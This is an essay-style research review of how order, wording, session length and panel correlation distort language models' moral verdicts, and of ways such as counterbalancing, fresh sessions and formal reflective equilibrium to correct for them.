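Their data showed no simple linear trend as the session went on. In Temkit's experiment, longer histories also had no more influence than shorter ones, though even an evenly mixed history made models more likely to answer "no". In judging tasks, a few earlier items may be enough to cause most of the distortion.

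Asking several questions about one case in a single prompt can also distort a model's answers. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), models scored different qualities of an essay. When they gave all the scores in one answer, a general impression of the essay influenced each score. Asking about each quality separately halved this effect. Someone who asks in one prompt whether an act was wrong, harmful and intentional may therefore get three answers that all reflect the same general impression of the act.

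### Spotting the morally relevant facts

Nearly all the evidence about models' moral judgment comes from short cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. All but possibly one, from 2021, gave models cases with most of the irrelevant facts already removed. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing "99% of the work" for the model and testing it on the rest. A third of the papers examined, some only indirectly, whether models could tell which facts matter, an ability the survey calls moral sensitivity. Only three examined whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

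In real life, the decisive fact may be one line in a patient's records, such as a note that she once refused the treatment her doctors now propose. Tests of recall don't measure whether a model would notice that line without being told what to look for. A recall question such as "Did the patient ever refuse treatment?" shares words with the note, but "What should the doctors do?" gives no such hint. In the simple model of attention, the decisive token would then have a smaller lead. With a lead of 5 units instead of 8, its share of attention among 1,000 tokens drops from 75% to 13%.

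Models may judge moral cases less well as the material before them grows. This is only a conjecture, but two findings make it plausible. Kilov and colleagues found that irrelevant details made several models do worse than people even on short cases. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which accuracy fell as the text grew, even though the models had retrieved the right information perfectly.

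*LongSafety* (2025) uses long documents, averaging 5,424 words, in 1,543 tasks, but it tests whether a model responds safely to risky requests, not whether it judges a case well. To measure the effect on verdicts, researchers could give a model the patient's case on its own, then inside files of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, with the note about her refusal at different points in the file. They could fill the files with unrelated text to measure the effect of length alone, then with other patients' records to see how similar facts change the result.

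### How this differs from fatigue

A model in a long session only superficially resembles a tired person, because ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Whatever builds up over a session is in the text, so starting a fresh session removes it, and the thousandth case of the day, given its own session, gets the same treatment as the first. A tired person can't recover so quickly, although the evidence that tiredness changes people's verdicts is weak.

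In Şenol's experiment, a model given a short, correct summary late in a conversation did far better than one given the full history. Both had reached the same turn, so the number of turns alone can't explain the gap. The summary also corrected the model's earlier mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from those mistakes and how much from length.

Repeated questioning over many days also had little effect. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots scored the same items day after day, in a different order each day. For every model, scores differed more from one day to the next than within a day, most likely because of the new order. For most models, lengthening the gap between scores by 24 days added only 0.06 to 0.14 points to the difference for presidential actions, and less for reforms. The main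 exception was a Mistral chatbot whose system changed partway through the month.

This evidence does not show that people are less consistent than models over a long session. Tired Swedish nurses rated urgency much as rested ones did, while the models Xie and Alanwar tested changed many verdicts when the batch changed. But the nurses' study could have missed changes in individual ratings, just as the models' overall accuracy did not reveal their changed verdicts.

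A fresh session removes the other cases from the context window, but it can't shorten the case itself. If a patient's file runs to 200,000 tokens, the model still has to find the one line that matters. Someone could summarize the file first, but whoever writes the summary has to decide which facts are morally relevant, which is most of what Snoswell and colleagues want models to do themselves.

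## Can repetition, counterbalancing and pooling remove the distortions?

The simplest remedy is to ask a model the same question many times and average the answers. This removes chance variation but leaves nearly all of the presentation effects. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models rate texts such as stories and news summaries by picking from a printed list of scores. Averaging over ten orders of the list brought the ratings closer to human ratings. Averaging ten answers to the list in its usual order produced only 8% of that improvement.

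Those models ran at a temperature of zero, where repeated answers hardly differ. But Huang found that repeated answers also differed little at a temperature of 1. When models rated how acceptable an action was, chance typically accounted for only about 10% of the variation between versions of the question with different wordings and scales. In 40% of cases, a model gave the same rating every time it got the same version.

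A researcher who can run a thousand queries should therefore vary the wording. Averaging over paraphrases removes the quirks of any single one, but the result depends on which paraphrases are in the set. Philosophers, for example, chose the rescue gamble 79% of the time under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. An equal mix of the two gives an average of about 56%, while a set with three "die" versions for every "saved" version gives 67%. Both averages still depend on wording, and the data don't show which mix is right. Someone also has to check that every paraphrase keeps the facts, which Gemini's rewrites of Reddit posts didn't always do.

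### A fresh session for each case

Judging each case in a fresh session removes all influence from earlier cases, earlier verdicts and other texts in a batch. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a way to get the same isolation within a single prompt, using a mask that stops each question's tokens from drawing on those of the other questions. Without the mask, nobody could check one answer unless they knew what else was in the prompt.

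Running each case in a fresh session doesn't remove the effects of order and wording within the case. Bessis and colleagues used a fresh session for every trial, and GPT-4o's ratings of guilt still depended on which evidence came last. Correcting for this order effect requires presenting the evidence in both orders and combining the results.

### Swapping and averaging

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, split the log-odds of choosing an option much as *BayesJudge* does, into a lean toward the option, *L*, and a position bias, *b*, which is added when the option comes first and subtracted when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels *b* and gives *L*, but averaging the two probabilities generally doesn't give the probability that corresponds to *L*.

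Suppose *L* is 1 and *b* is 4. The model chooses the option 99.3% of the time when it comes first and 4.7% when it comes second, an average of 52%. Without the position bias, it would choose the option 73% of the time. A model with the same bias but no lean would choose it 98.2% of the time when it comes first and 1.8% when it comes second, an average of 50%. With either model, a researcher who asked ten times in each order would more likely than not see every answer follow the position. If that happened with both, the researcher couldn't tell them apart.

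An average near one half across the two orders may come from a weak preference under a strong bias, or from no preference at all. Huang's results suggest that indecision often contributes, because models gave inconsistent answers mainly on dilemmas where their separately measured stance was close to zero. When a model gives opposite answers in the two orders, the researcher should record the case as undecided unless there is other evidence of a preference.

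Cai and colleagues also prove that a researcher can sometimes separate the bias from the preference without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose a model has to say which of two wrongs is worse, and the pairs are a lie and a theft, a theft and a broken promise, and a broken promise and a lie, printed in that order. Adding up the log-odds of choosing the first option gives

(lie − theft + *b*) + (theft − promise + *b*) + (promise − lie + *b*) = 3*b*

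The preferences cancel and only the bias remains. This could halve the number of queries, but it assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair. Huang's poor results in predicting the bias on individual dilemmas are a reason to treat that assumption cautiously.

Swapping also corrects only for the feature that the researcher swaps. Printing "yes" and "no" in both orders does not remove a bias toward answering "yes", such as the one Huang found in GPT-5.6-Luna. Asking both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" cancels that bias in the average if it is equally strong for both questions, but the researcher may never learn that it existed.

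### Too many orders to test

Two options can appear in only two orders, but ten cases in one conversation can appear in 3,628,800 (10 × 9 × … × 1). At one order per second, running them all would take exactly six weeks, and fifteen cases would take about 41,000 years. If each of the ten cases also has two answer options that can appear in either order, the total rises to 3.7 billion.

Researchers therefore have to use a sample of the possible orders. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, averaging over orders clearly brought the ratings closer to people's in only eight of twelve comparisons, mostly for the models with the strongest bias. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Xu and colleagues had chosen the orders so that each score appeared equally often in each position, but random orders did about as well.

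They balanced the positions by rotating the list, moving the first score to the end each time, and did the same with the reversed list. Simple rotation is a poor choice for moral cases because it keeps most adjacent cases in the same order. With ten cases, if the footbridge case comes just before the switch case in the original list, it does so in nine of the ten rotations. Random orders avoid this, as do sets of ten orders in which each case directly follows every other case exactly once.

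The sample of cases also matters, because a test made up of easy cases can hide position bias, as in Huang's experiment. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba that ran every answer order on four commercial models. Position bias was detectable only where the models got roughly 60 to 95% of the questions right. Above that range, the order had too little room to make a difference.

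### Answers in the model's own words

Another approach is to remove the answer options. Huang described each dilemma and its two possible courses of action, then asked the models to state in their own words what they would do. A second model read each reply and recorded the course chosen or the lack of a clear choice.

The models rarely hedged. Two judge models from different families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had chosen a course of action. Reordering the judges' options, relabelling them and repeating the question reversed no verdicts.

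This high agreement shows that the replies were easy to read, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were sound. Comparing the verdicts with separate ratings of how acceptable each course of action was provides better evidence. Across dilemmas, the two measures had a median correlation of 0.87. That is high for methods with such different formats, though it leaves about a quarter of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other.

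Free-text answers remove the bias toward particular labels, such as "yes", "no", "A" and "B", and allow a model to give an undecided answer. But they can't remove the effects of the story's wording or of which course of action the prompt mentions first. Asking a model what it would do is also different from asking what is permissible, and the two answers may not match.

### Models that can't use the order

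Engineers can also change the model so that the order of the options can't affect it. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes two parts of an ordinary language model. Tokens normally get consecutive position numbers, so option B starts where option A ended, but in Set-LLM every option starts from the same number. A mask also stops the model from using one option to process another, while letting it use all of them to process the text that follows. Egressy and Stühmer prove that reordering the options then leaves the output unchanged, apart from rounding errors.

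The altered model, Set-LLM, needs further training but then only one run per question. On a set of science questions, an ordinary version of Gemma 2B was right 56% of the time on average, but it was right in every order on only 27% of them. The Set-LLM version got 65% right whatever the order.

Gentler methods leave some of the problem in place. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on questions with shuffled options. After three rounds of training, reshuffling the options once still changed about 6% of the models' answers. Averaging over rotations reduced this to between 2 and 3%. Sorting the options alphabetically makes the answers perfectly repeatable, but the bias remains and alphabetical order determines which option it favors. Sorting from Z to A instead changed 7 to 8% of the answers.

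Prism-1 goes further than Set-LLM. It scores each option without access to the others, then turns the scores into probabilities. Neither reordering the options nor adding an irrelevant one can change which of the original options scores highest, whereas in Set-LLM an added irrelevant option could still move the answer from one original option to another. Prism-1's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that of an ordinary model trained on the same data. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer found a similar weakness to Set-LLM's in people, whose ratings of pushing the man off the footbridge rose when extra options were added.

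However, adding an option can sometimes legitimately change how the original options compare morally. Suppose someone can either stay outside a burning building or rescue one child at great risk. Many people think both are permissible. If she could rescue two children at the same risk, rescuing only one would seem wrong, although staying outside may still be permissible. Prism-1 could reflect this change only if the story mentioned the second child. Teng and colleagues accept that their design suits decisions in which each option can be judged on its own.

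Neither design has a published test on moral dilemmas. Prism-1 also gives its answer without reasoning first. Egressy and Stühmer suggest that their method could also handle a set of supporting documents. In principle, it could then treat the evidence for and against a defendant as unordered, which would remove that evidence-order effect. It couldn't treat the sentences of a story as unordered, because their order is part of the meaning.

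### What a panel of models adds

If each model has its own faults, a panel might average them out. How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of *n* judges makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The sum of their errors has variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

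σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

If judges' errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is zero, and averaging 100 judges reduces the variance to 1% of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.6, averaging three judges reduces it to 73%, and 100 judges reduce it only to 60.4%. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 60%. The panel of 100 is equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, by the formula *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

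A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two chatbot replies and compared their choices with reference answers. The table gives results for 300 pairs from a dataset built for safety research.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Average judge correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
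| Five small open models | 0.29 | 2.3 | 65% | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68.0% |
| All of these (eleven models) | 0.25 | 3.1 | 67% | 71.3% |

Although the three leading models come from different companies, their errors were the most correlated, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the average of the three individually. Mixing strong and weak models produced the most independent evidence. But on 400 pairs from another dataset, the three leading models beat the mixed panel by 93.3% to 91.5%, so greater independence doesn't guarantee a more accurate panel.

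*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were as informative as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the prompt, reversing the labels and raising the temperature barely changed the correlation between the models' errors. Having the models reason first increased it from 0.39 to 0.46, so reasoning, which can reduce position bias, may also make a panel's errors more alike.

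These correlations may be somewhat too high, because both experiments count any departure from the reference answer as an error. If a reference answer is wrong, all the good judges will be marked wrong on that item. Three perfect judges would have a correlation of 1, since they would be marked wrong only on the mislabeled items. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among weaker models, but those models make many errors of their own. The problem would be worse for moral dilemmas, which often have no agreed answer.

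Even when there is no known right answer, correlation between models' verdicts determines how much evidence their agreement provides. Ten models judging 100 cases produce 1,000 verdicts but fewer than 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two systems looked statistically significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each item once.

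The formula applies only to errors that average out to zero. If every judge leans the same way by an amount *B*, their average is off by *B* no matter how many judges there are. A panel may cancel some position bias, since some models favor the first option and others the last, but swapping the options cancels it more reliably. The effect of evidence order is harder to average out across models, because both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave extra weight to the evidence presented last.

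### Exaggerated effects and little variation

Models can also share a bias with people and show it more strongly. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. In one of them, a company chairman approves a profitable plan and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the plan harms the environment, 82% of people say he harmed it intentionally, but when the plan helps, only 23% say he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini always said the harm was intentional and never said the help was.

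The models' ratings of blame and praise also varied less than people's, even though Almeida and colleagues had chosen high temperatures to encourage variety. For the harmful plan, the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 6 was 1.32 for people and 0.30 for the average model. There were exceptions, such as Gemini's ratings of praise for the helpful plan, which varied more than people's. These models are old, but Huang's repeated ratings show that some newer models also vary little.

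Low variation makes an average look more trustworthy than it is. With 100 answers each, the standard error would be 0.13 for people and 0.03 for the average model. The smaller figure means only that another 100 answers to the same question would have nearly the same average. If the model exaggerates the effect of the question's framing, collecting more answers will give a more precise estimate of the exaggerated effect without removing it.

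Repetition also can't settle whether the chairman effect is a bias. Philosophers dispute this, because perhaps an act's moral character should affect whether we call it intentional.

### What researchers can do with people

Most of these remedies came from research on people. Survey designers reverse questions, rotate options and give different respondents different orders. They can also imitate a fresh session by having each person judge only one case. With 50 people per case, 100 cases would take 5,000 people, which is expensive but possible. People's errors may also be more independent than models'. Kohli estimates that small panels of people are worth four to six independent judges on the sentence task, but the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and so leaves out habits that individuals share.

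A survey like this gives the average verdict of a group. It can't show whether one person's principles fit her own verdicts, because that takes many verdicts from the same person, and nobody can make her forget the previous case. Averaging across people doesn't solve this, since the midpoint of the switch case's two average ratings in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 3.7, may not be the considered view of anyone in either group. Waiting a few weeks between cases would help somewhat, but she may still remember the earlier case or have changed her mind for good reasons.

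A model can judge all 100 cases in separate sessions. This advantage over human judges is smaller for famous cases, because a fresh session can't remove what the model learned about trolley problems in training.

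## Can a judge that sees each case alone still carry out reflective equilibrium?

Using a fresh session for every case keeps a model's judgment of the footbridge case from influencing its verdict on the switch case. But reflective equilibrium depends on that kind of influence. Someone who approves of diverting the trolley but condemns pushing a person off the footbridge is supposed to consider the two cases together, ask what distinguishes them, and revise a verdict or a principle if nothing does. A model that sees only one case at a time can't do this. Putting both cases in one prompt lets the model compare them, but it also brings back the effects of order and length.

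A researcher could collect the verdicts separately and compare them afterward. This assumes that a verdict on a case seen alone is the judge's real opinion of it, but experiments on people suggest that showing a case alone can itself influence the verdict.

### Alone and side by side

In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies in which 719 people compared or separately rated two kinds of killing. Someone either kills a person directly and saves many others, or kills a person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, and saves only a few. People who evaluated the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but those who evaluated them together rated the indirect killing as worse. The same reversal appeared when each person evaluated the acts both ways.

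Such a reversal isn't necessarily a contradiction. A person can call a mouse large and an elephant small without believing that the mouse is bigger, because she compares each animal with others of its kind. People may likewise judge a killing they see alone by comparing it with whatever similar acts come to mind.

That explanation doesn't cover another of the reversals. In a matching task, people typically fill in the number that would make two options equal, such as how many lives the direct killing would have to save. Their answer implies which act they consider better given the actual numbers. People favored the direct killing more often in matching than when they chose between the acts. They saw the two acts side by side in both tasks, so they should have ranked them the same way. People who said they trusted their intuitions more were more prone to these reversals.

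Joint evaluation arguably deserves more authority, because it is hard to judge how much "saves many" should count without something to compare it with, and a principle has to cover both acts anyway. But a comparison may also draw too much attention to the most obvious difference, which here is the number of people saved. And a bystander on a footbridge has to decide whether to push, not whether pushing is better than some other killing elsewhere.

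Neither setting seems authoritative in general. If a ranking reverses between them, it isn't yet a considered judgment, and a principle that fits the verdicts in only one setting has weak support. Landy and colleagues favor a more troubling view, that people at least sometimes construct their moral judgments on the spot to suit the task. In those instances, a better procedure would have no prior opinion to uncover. But they picked acts that pit directness against numbers, so their results don't show how often ordinary pairs of cases would reverse.

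Huang found that models' separate ratings of two courses of action mostly predicted which one they would choose, but the dilemmas weren't designed to make separate ratings and choices disagree.

### Half a million pairs

Comparing cases two at a time is a reasonable compromise. The model sees enough to make a comparison, the prompt stays short, and there are only two orders to balance. With 1,000 cases, there are

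1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

or 999,000 queries with both orders. At one query per second, that would take less than twelve days. Comparing three cases at a time in all six orders would take 997,002,000 queries, or almost 32 years at the same speed. Running many queries at once would shorten this, but the numbers grow so fast that larger groups are out of the question.

A survey of all the pairs would identify the comparisons that depend on which case comes first, and the researcher could set those aside as undecided. The survey would also test a principle severely. A thousand cases could include many pairs that differ only in whether the death is a means or a side effect. If the Doctrine of the Double Effect fits the famous trolley cases only by luck, it should fail on many of these pairs.

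But suppose the doctrine fits 94% of the relevant pairs. The other 6% may be mistaken verdicts, or they may show that the doctrine needs an exception. Adding a separate exception for every misfit would raise the fit to 100% but explain nothing. However many pairs are collected, someone still has to decide how many verdicts to give up for a simpler principle.

### Do the comparisons form a ranking?

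Verdicts on pairs of acts can each look sensible but conflict when taken together. If a judge considers A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no principle that ranks acts by how wrong they are can fit all three verdicts. Verdicts that avoid such circles are called transitive.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five models for transitivity in early 2026. The researchers used short descriptions, taken from earlier research, of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which make 21 pairs. They grouped the descriptions into six sets by severity and presented each set's pairs in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They used the probabilities for each model's first token to measure how likely it was to pick either wrong as the worse one.

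In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices formed a ranking. A model that chose at random would produce a ranking about once in 400 attempts, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs are free of circles. In just eight of those 36 sets, the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Six of the eight came from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the circular judgments that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven wrongs under one order and second least bad under the other, and most of the other wrongs also moved from one end of the ranking to the other.

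Position bias could produce this pattern. If the seven wrongs always appear in the same relative order, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the options in every pair will reverse that ranking.

Averaging can also produce a ranking that appears in none of the individual sets. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models had a ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

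| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Each set contains a circular ranking, but the average ranks A as the worst, then B, then C. The researchers averaged over different levels of severity as well as both orders, so their result doesn't count against averaging the two orders of a single pair. But it does mean researchers should check for circular rankings before combining different cases.

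These models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might make their rankings more stable. The design also excluded Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the necessary probabilities. The researchers cite evidence that people's moral choices are transitive, but they note that experiments on people pool repeated answers, which could hide intransitive choices.

### Adjusting verdicts and principles by program

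A computer program can do the adjusting without showing the cases to the model together. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal procedure. It starts from a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

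score = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when more of the starting commitments survive. The three weights add up to 1. The program finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. No step can lower the score and the number of combinations is finite, so the process always ends.

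Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the procedure to a small trolley example. The starting commitments are that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that the bystander may turn the trolley, and that the bystander must not push the man. They also include a general principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the program adopts this principle and gives up the commitment that the bystander may turn the trolley.

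These are Anna's verdicts, and the program has moved her to Ben's position. She could have kept her view of the switch if faithfulness had been given far more weight, or if the list had included a principle that distinguishes killing as a means from killing as a side effect. So the result depends on weights and candidate principles that somebody has to supply. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix the weights, they should vary with the topic, or each person may choose her own.

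### Different starting points, different endings

Critics of reflective equilibrium, including Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson, have argued that it is path-dependent, meaning that the result depends on the order of the adjustments or on arbitrary choices. The formal model confirms part of this. In one example by Beisbart and colleagues, two rival principles fit the starting commitments equally well, and the program chooses between them at random. Either choice leads to a stable result with the best possible score.

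Freivogel measured how common such outcomes are in 26,000 simulations with randomly generated arguments. In 13,621 of them, the program reached at least one full equilibrium, a best-scoring state in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. Only one such equilibrium was reachable in 77% of these. The starting commitments mattered more. When two sets on the same topic each led to a single equilibrium, it was the same one in only 27% of cases (648 of 2,444).

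The process still brought different views closer together, raising the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%. In another test, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting positions on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, and those 870 reached only 22 different equilibria. But every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in another. Freivogel concludes that the method can justify several views without justifying just anything.

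These topics had seven sentences each and no moral content, so the percentages don't carry over to real ethics. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran a wider set of simulations. They drew no general conclusion about how well the procedure works, because the results depended too much on details such as the weights and the number of sentences.

This program processes all the sentences at once, so the order of the cases can't affect it. People usually meet cases one at a time, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten people who did so. Each simulated person had a rule made up of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases could differ from it and still fall under the rule. When an intuition about a new case conflicted with the rule, the person could change the typical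 case, change the limit, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision.

When the ten started with different rules, they rarely agreed at the end. They often disagreed even when they started with the same rule, and having more intuitions made them disagree more. They agreed consistently only if they also shared several other things, including their habits for resolving conflicts and the order in which they considered the cases.

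This result weakens the hope that more cases will lead to better principles, but two features of the simulation may exaggerate the problem. The simulated people could never reopen a verdict, so early cases had a permanent influence, whereas a real person or a machine could revise earlier verdicts. Most of the simulations also assigned intuitions at random, so there was often no pattern for a rule to capture. But even when the intuitions followed a partial pattern, the pattern helped only if there were few intuitions.

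The order of the cases could affect the outcome even though the simulated intuitions didn't depend on presentation. A model whose verdicts on single cases never changed could therefore still reach different principles if it considered the cases in a different order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal by Slavny and colleagues for a "directed" reflective equilibrium, which specifies a sequence for considering the cases. Everyone who followed it would face the same cases in the same order, but someone would have to justify choosing that sequence over others.

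### Attempts with language models

Some work linking reflective equilibrium to language models only draws an analogy. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the text a model first learns from to unrefined moral intuitions, and the human ratings used in later training to considered judgments. It also compares deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave to testing an equilibrium for weaknesses. This may be a useful way to think about training, but it isn't an experiment in which a model revised its verdicts and principles.

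*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022) describes an experiment, though not on moral cases. The researchers trained small models on texts by simulated authors, in an artificial language that could only rank objects. Each author was consistent, but the models tended to reproduce the majority view on each sentence, and majority views can conflict. If one author ranks three objects A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A model trained on these authors' texts can therefore end up with a circular ranking.

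The researchers then had each model write out what followed from a few of its beliefs, and trained it on what it wrote. After many rounds, the models contradicted themselves much less and their beliefs became more stable. The researchers left open whether this would work for large models trained on ordinary language.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes a procedure for large models that starts with the model's answer to every question. It repeatedly picks one question and has the model answer it again in light of all its other current answers. It favors sets of answers to which the model assigns a high probability as a whole. This resembles reflective equilibrium, since any answer can change to fit the rest, but the model doesn't have to state any principles.

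The theory assumes that a set of answers has the same probability whatever order the model gives them in. Suppose a model approves of the switch with a probability of 80% and then condemns the push with a probability of 75%. The probability of both verdicts is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. If the push comes first, and the model condemns it with a probability of 80% and then approves of the switch with a probability of 75%, the result is again 60%. Approval of the switch is lower when it comes second, but the pair of verdicts is equally probable in either order. This is like the harmless updating that Horne and Livengood describe. If approval of the switch fell to 50% when it came second, the probability of the pair would be 40%, and the assumption would fail.

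The paper acknowledges that placing the answers one after another in a prompt breaks this assumption to some extent, and that how well the assumption holds in practice is unclear. According to the paper, the problem should be mild when different kinds of questions are well mixed. But Xie and Alanwar used random batches in their experiment, and many verdicts still changed from one batch to another.

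No published experiment seems to have had a language model weigh explicit moral principles against its verdicts on a large number of cases and revise both. Researchers could build one from existing parts by collecting each verdict in a fresh session and using other fresh sessions to ask what each principle implies about each case. With 1,000 cases and 20 principles, asking about every pair would take 20,000 queries before any counterbalancing. A program like the one by Beisbart and colleagues could then look for the best combination of principles and verdicts, without putting two cases in the same prompt.

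This would solve the bookkeeping part of the problem. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that principles and theories can affect the equilibrium only by persuading the person who is reflecting. A program that deletes Anna's verdict on the switch hasn't persuaded her of anything. The researchers would have to show the model the case again with the principle and the arguments on both sides, vary the order of those arguments, and see whether the model changed its verdict. If it kept its original verdict, the program's solution wouldn't be an equilibrium for that model.

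### Many runs of one model

Path dependence is less of a problem for a model than for a person, because a model can start again. A philosopher who has spent years adjusting her principles and verdicts to fit each other can't forget the result and start over. A researcher could run a model a thousand times, varying the starting verdicts and the order of cases, and record where each run ended. A verdict that survived in nearly every run would have passed a test for path dependence that no human verdict has faced.

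If a person can accept, reject or have no view on each of 100 sentences, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible starting points, so the researcher could test only a sample. The weights are easier to cover. Beisbart and colleagues proved that if several settings of the weights lead to the same best results, so does every mixture of those settings. If a few extreme settings agree, the researcher therefore doesn't need to test the settings between them.

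However, all thousand runs would use the same model. If most of the text it learned from condemns pushing the man, the runs may all end with that verdict, wherever they began. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains that making answers more coherent can improve their accuracy because the model already learned the needed information in its original training. That is encouraging for factual questions, but for moral questions it means that the procedure may only recover the opinions that were most common or most consistent in the training text.

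Baumgaertner and Lassiter make a similar point about people, who may reach the same conclusions because they made similar choices in the process, not because of anything about the subject matter. People also share upbringings and textbooks. Using models from several companies would help a little, but the errors of those models are often correlated too.

Disagreement between runs would be easier to interpret than agreement. If half of the thousand runs approved of the switch and half condemned it, the researcher would know that reflection doesn't settle the case for this model, even though every run had the same training. If all thousand approved, she would still have to determine whether the agreement came from the arguments or the training data.
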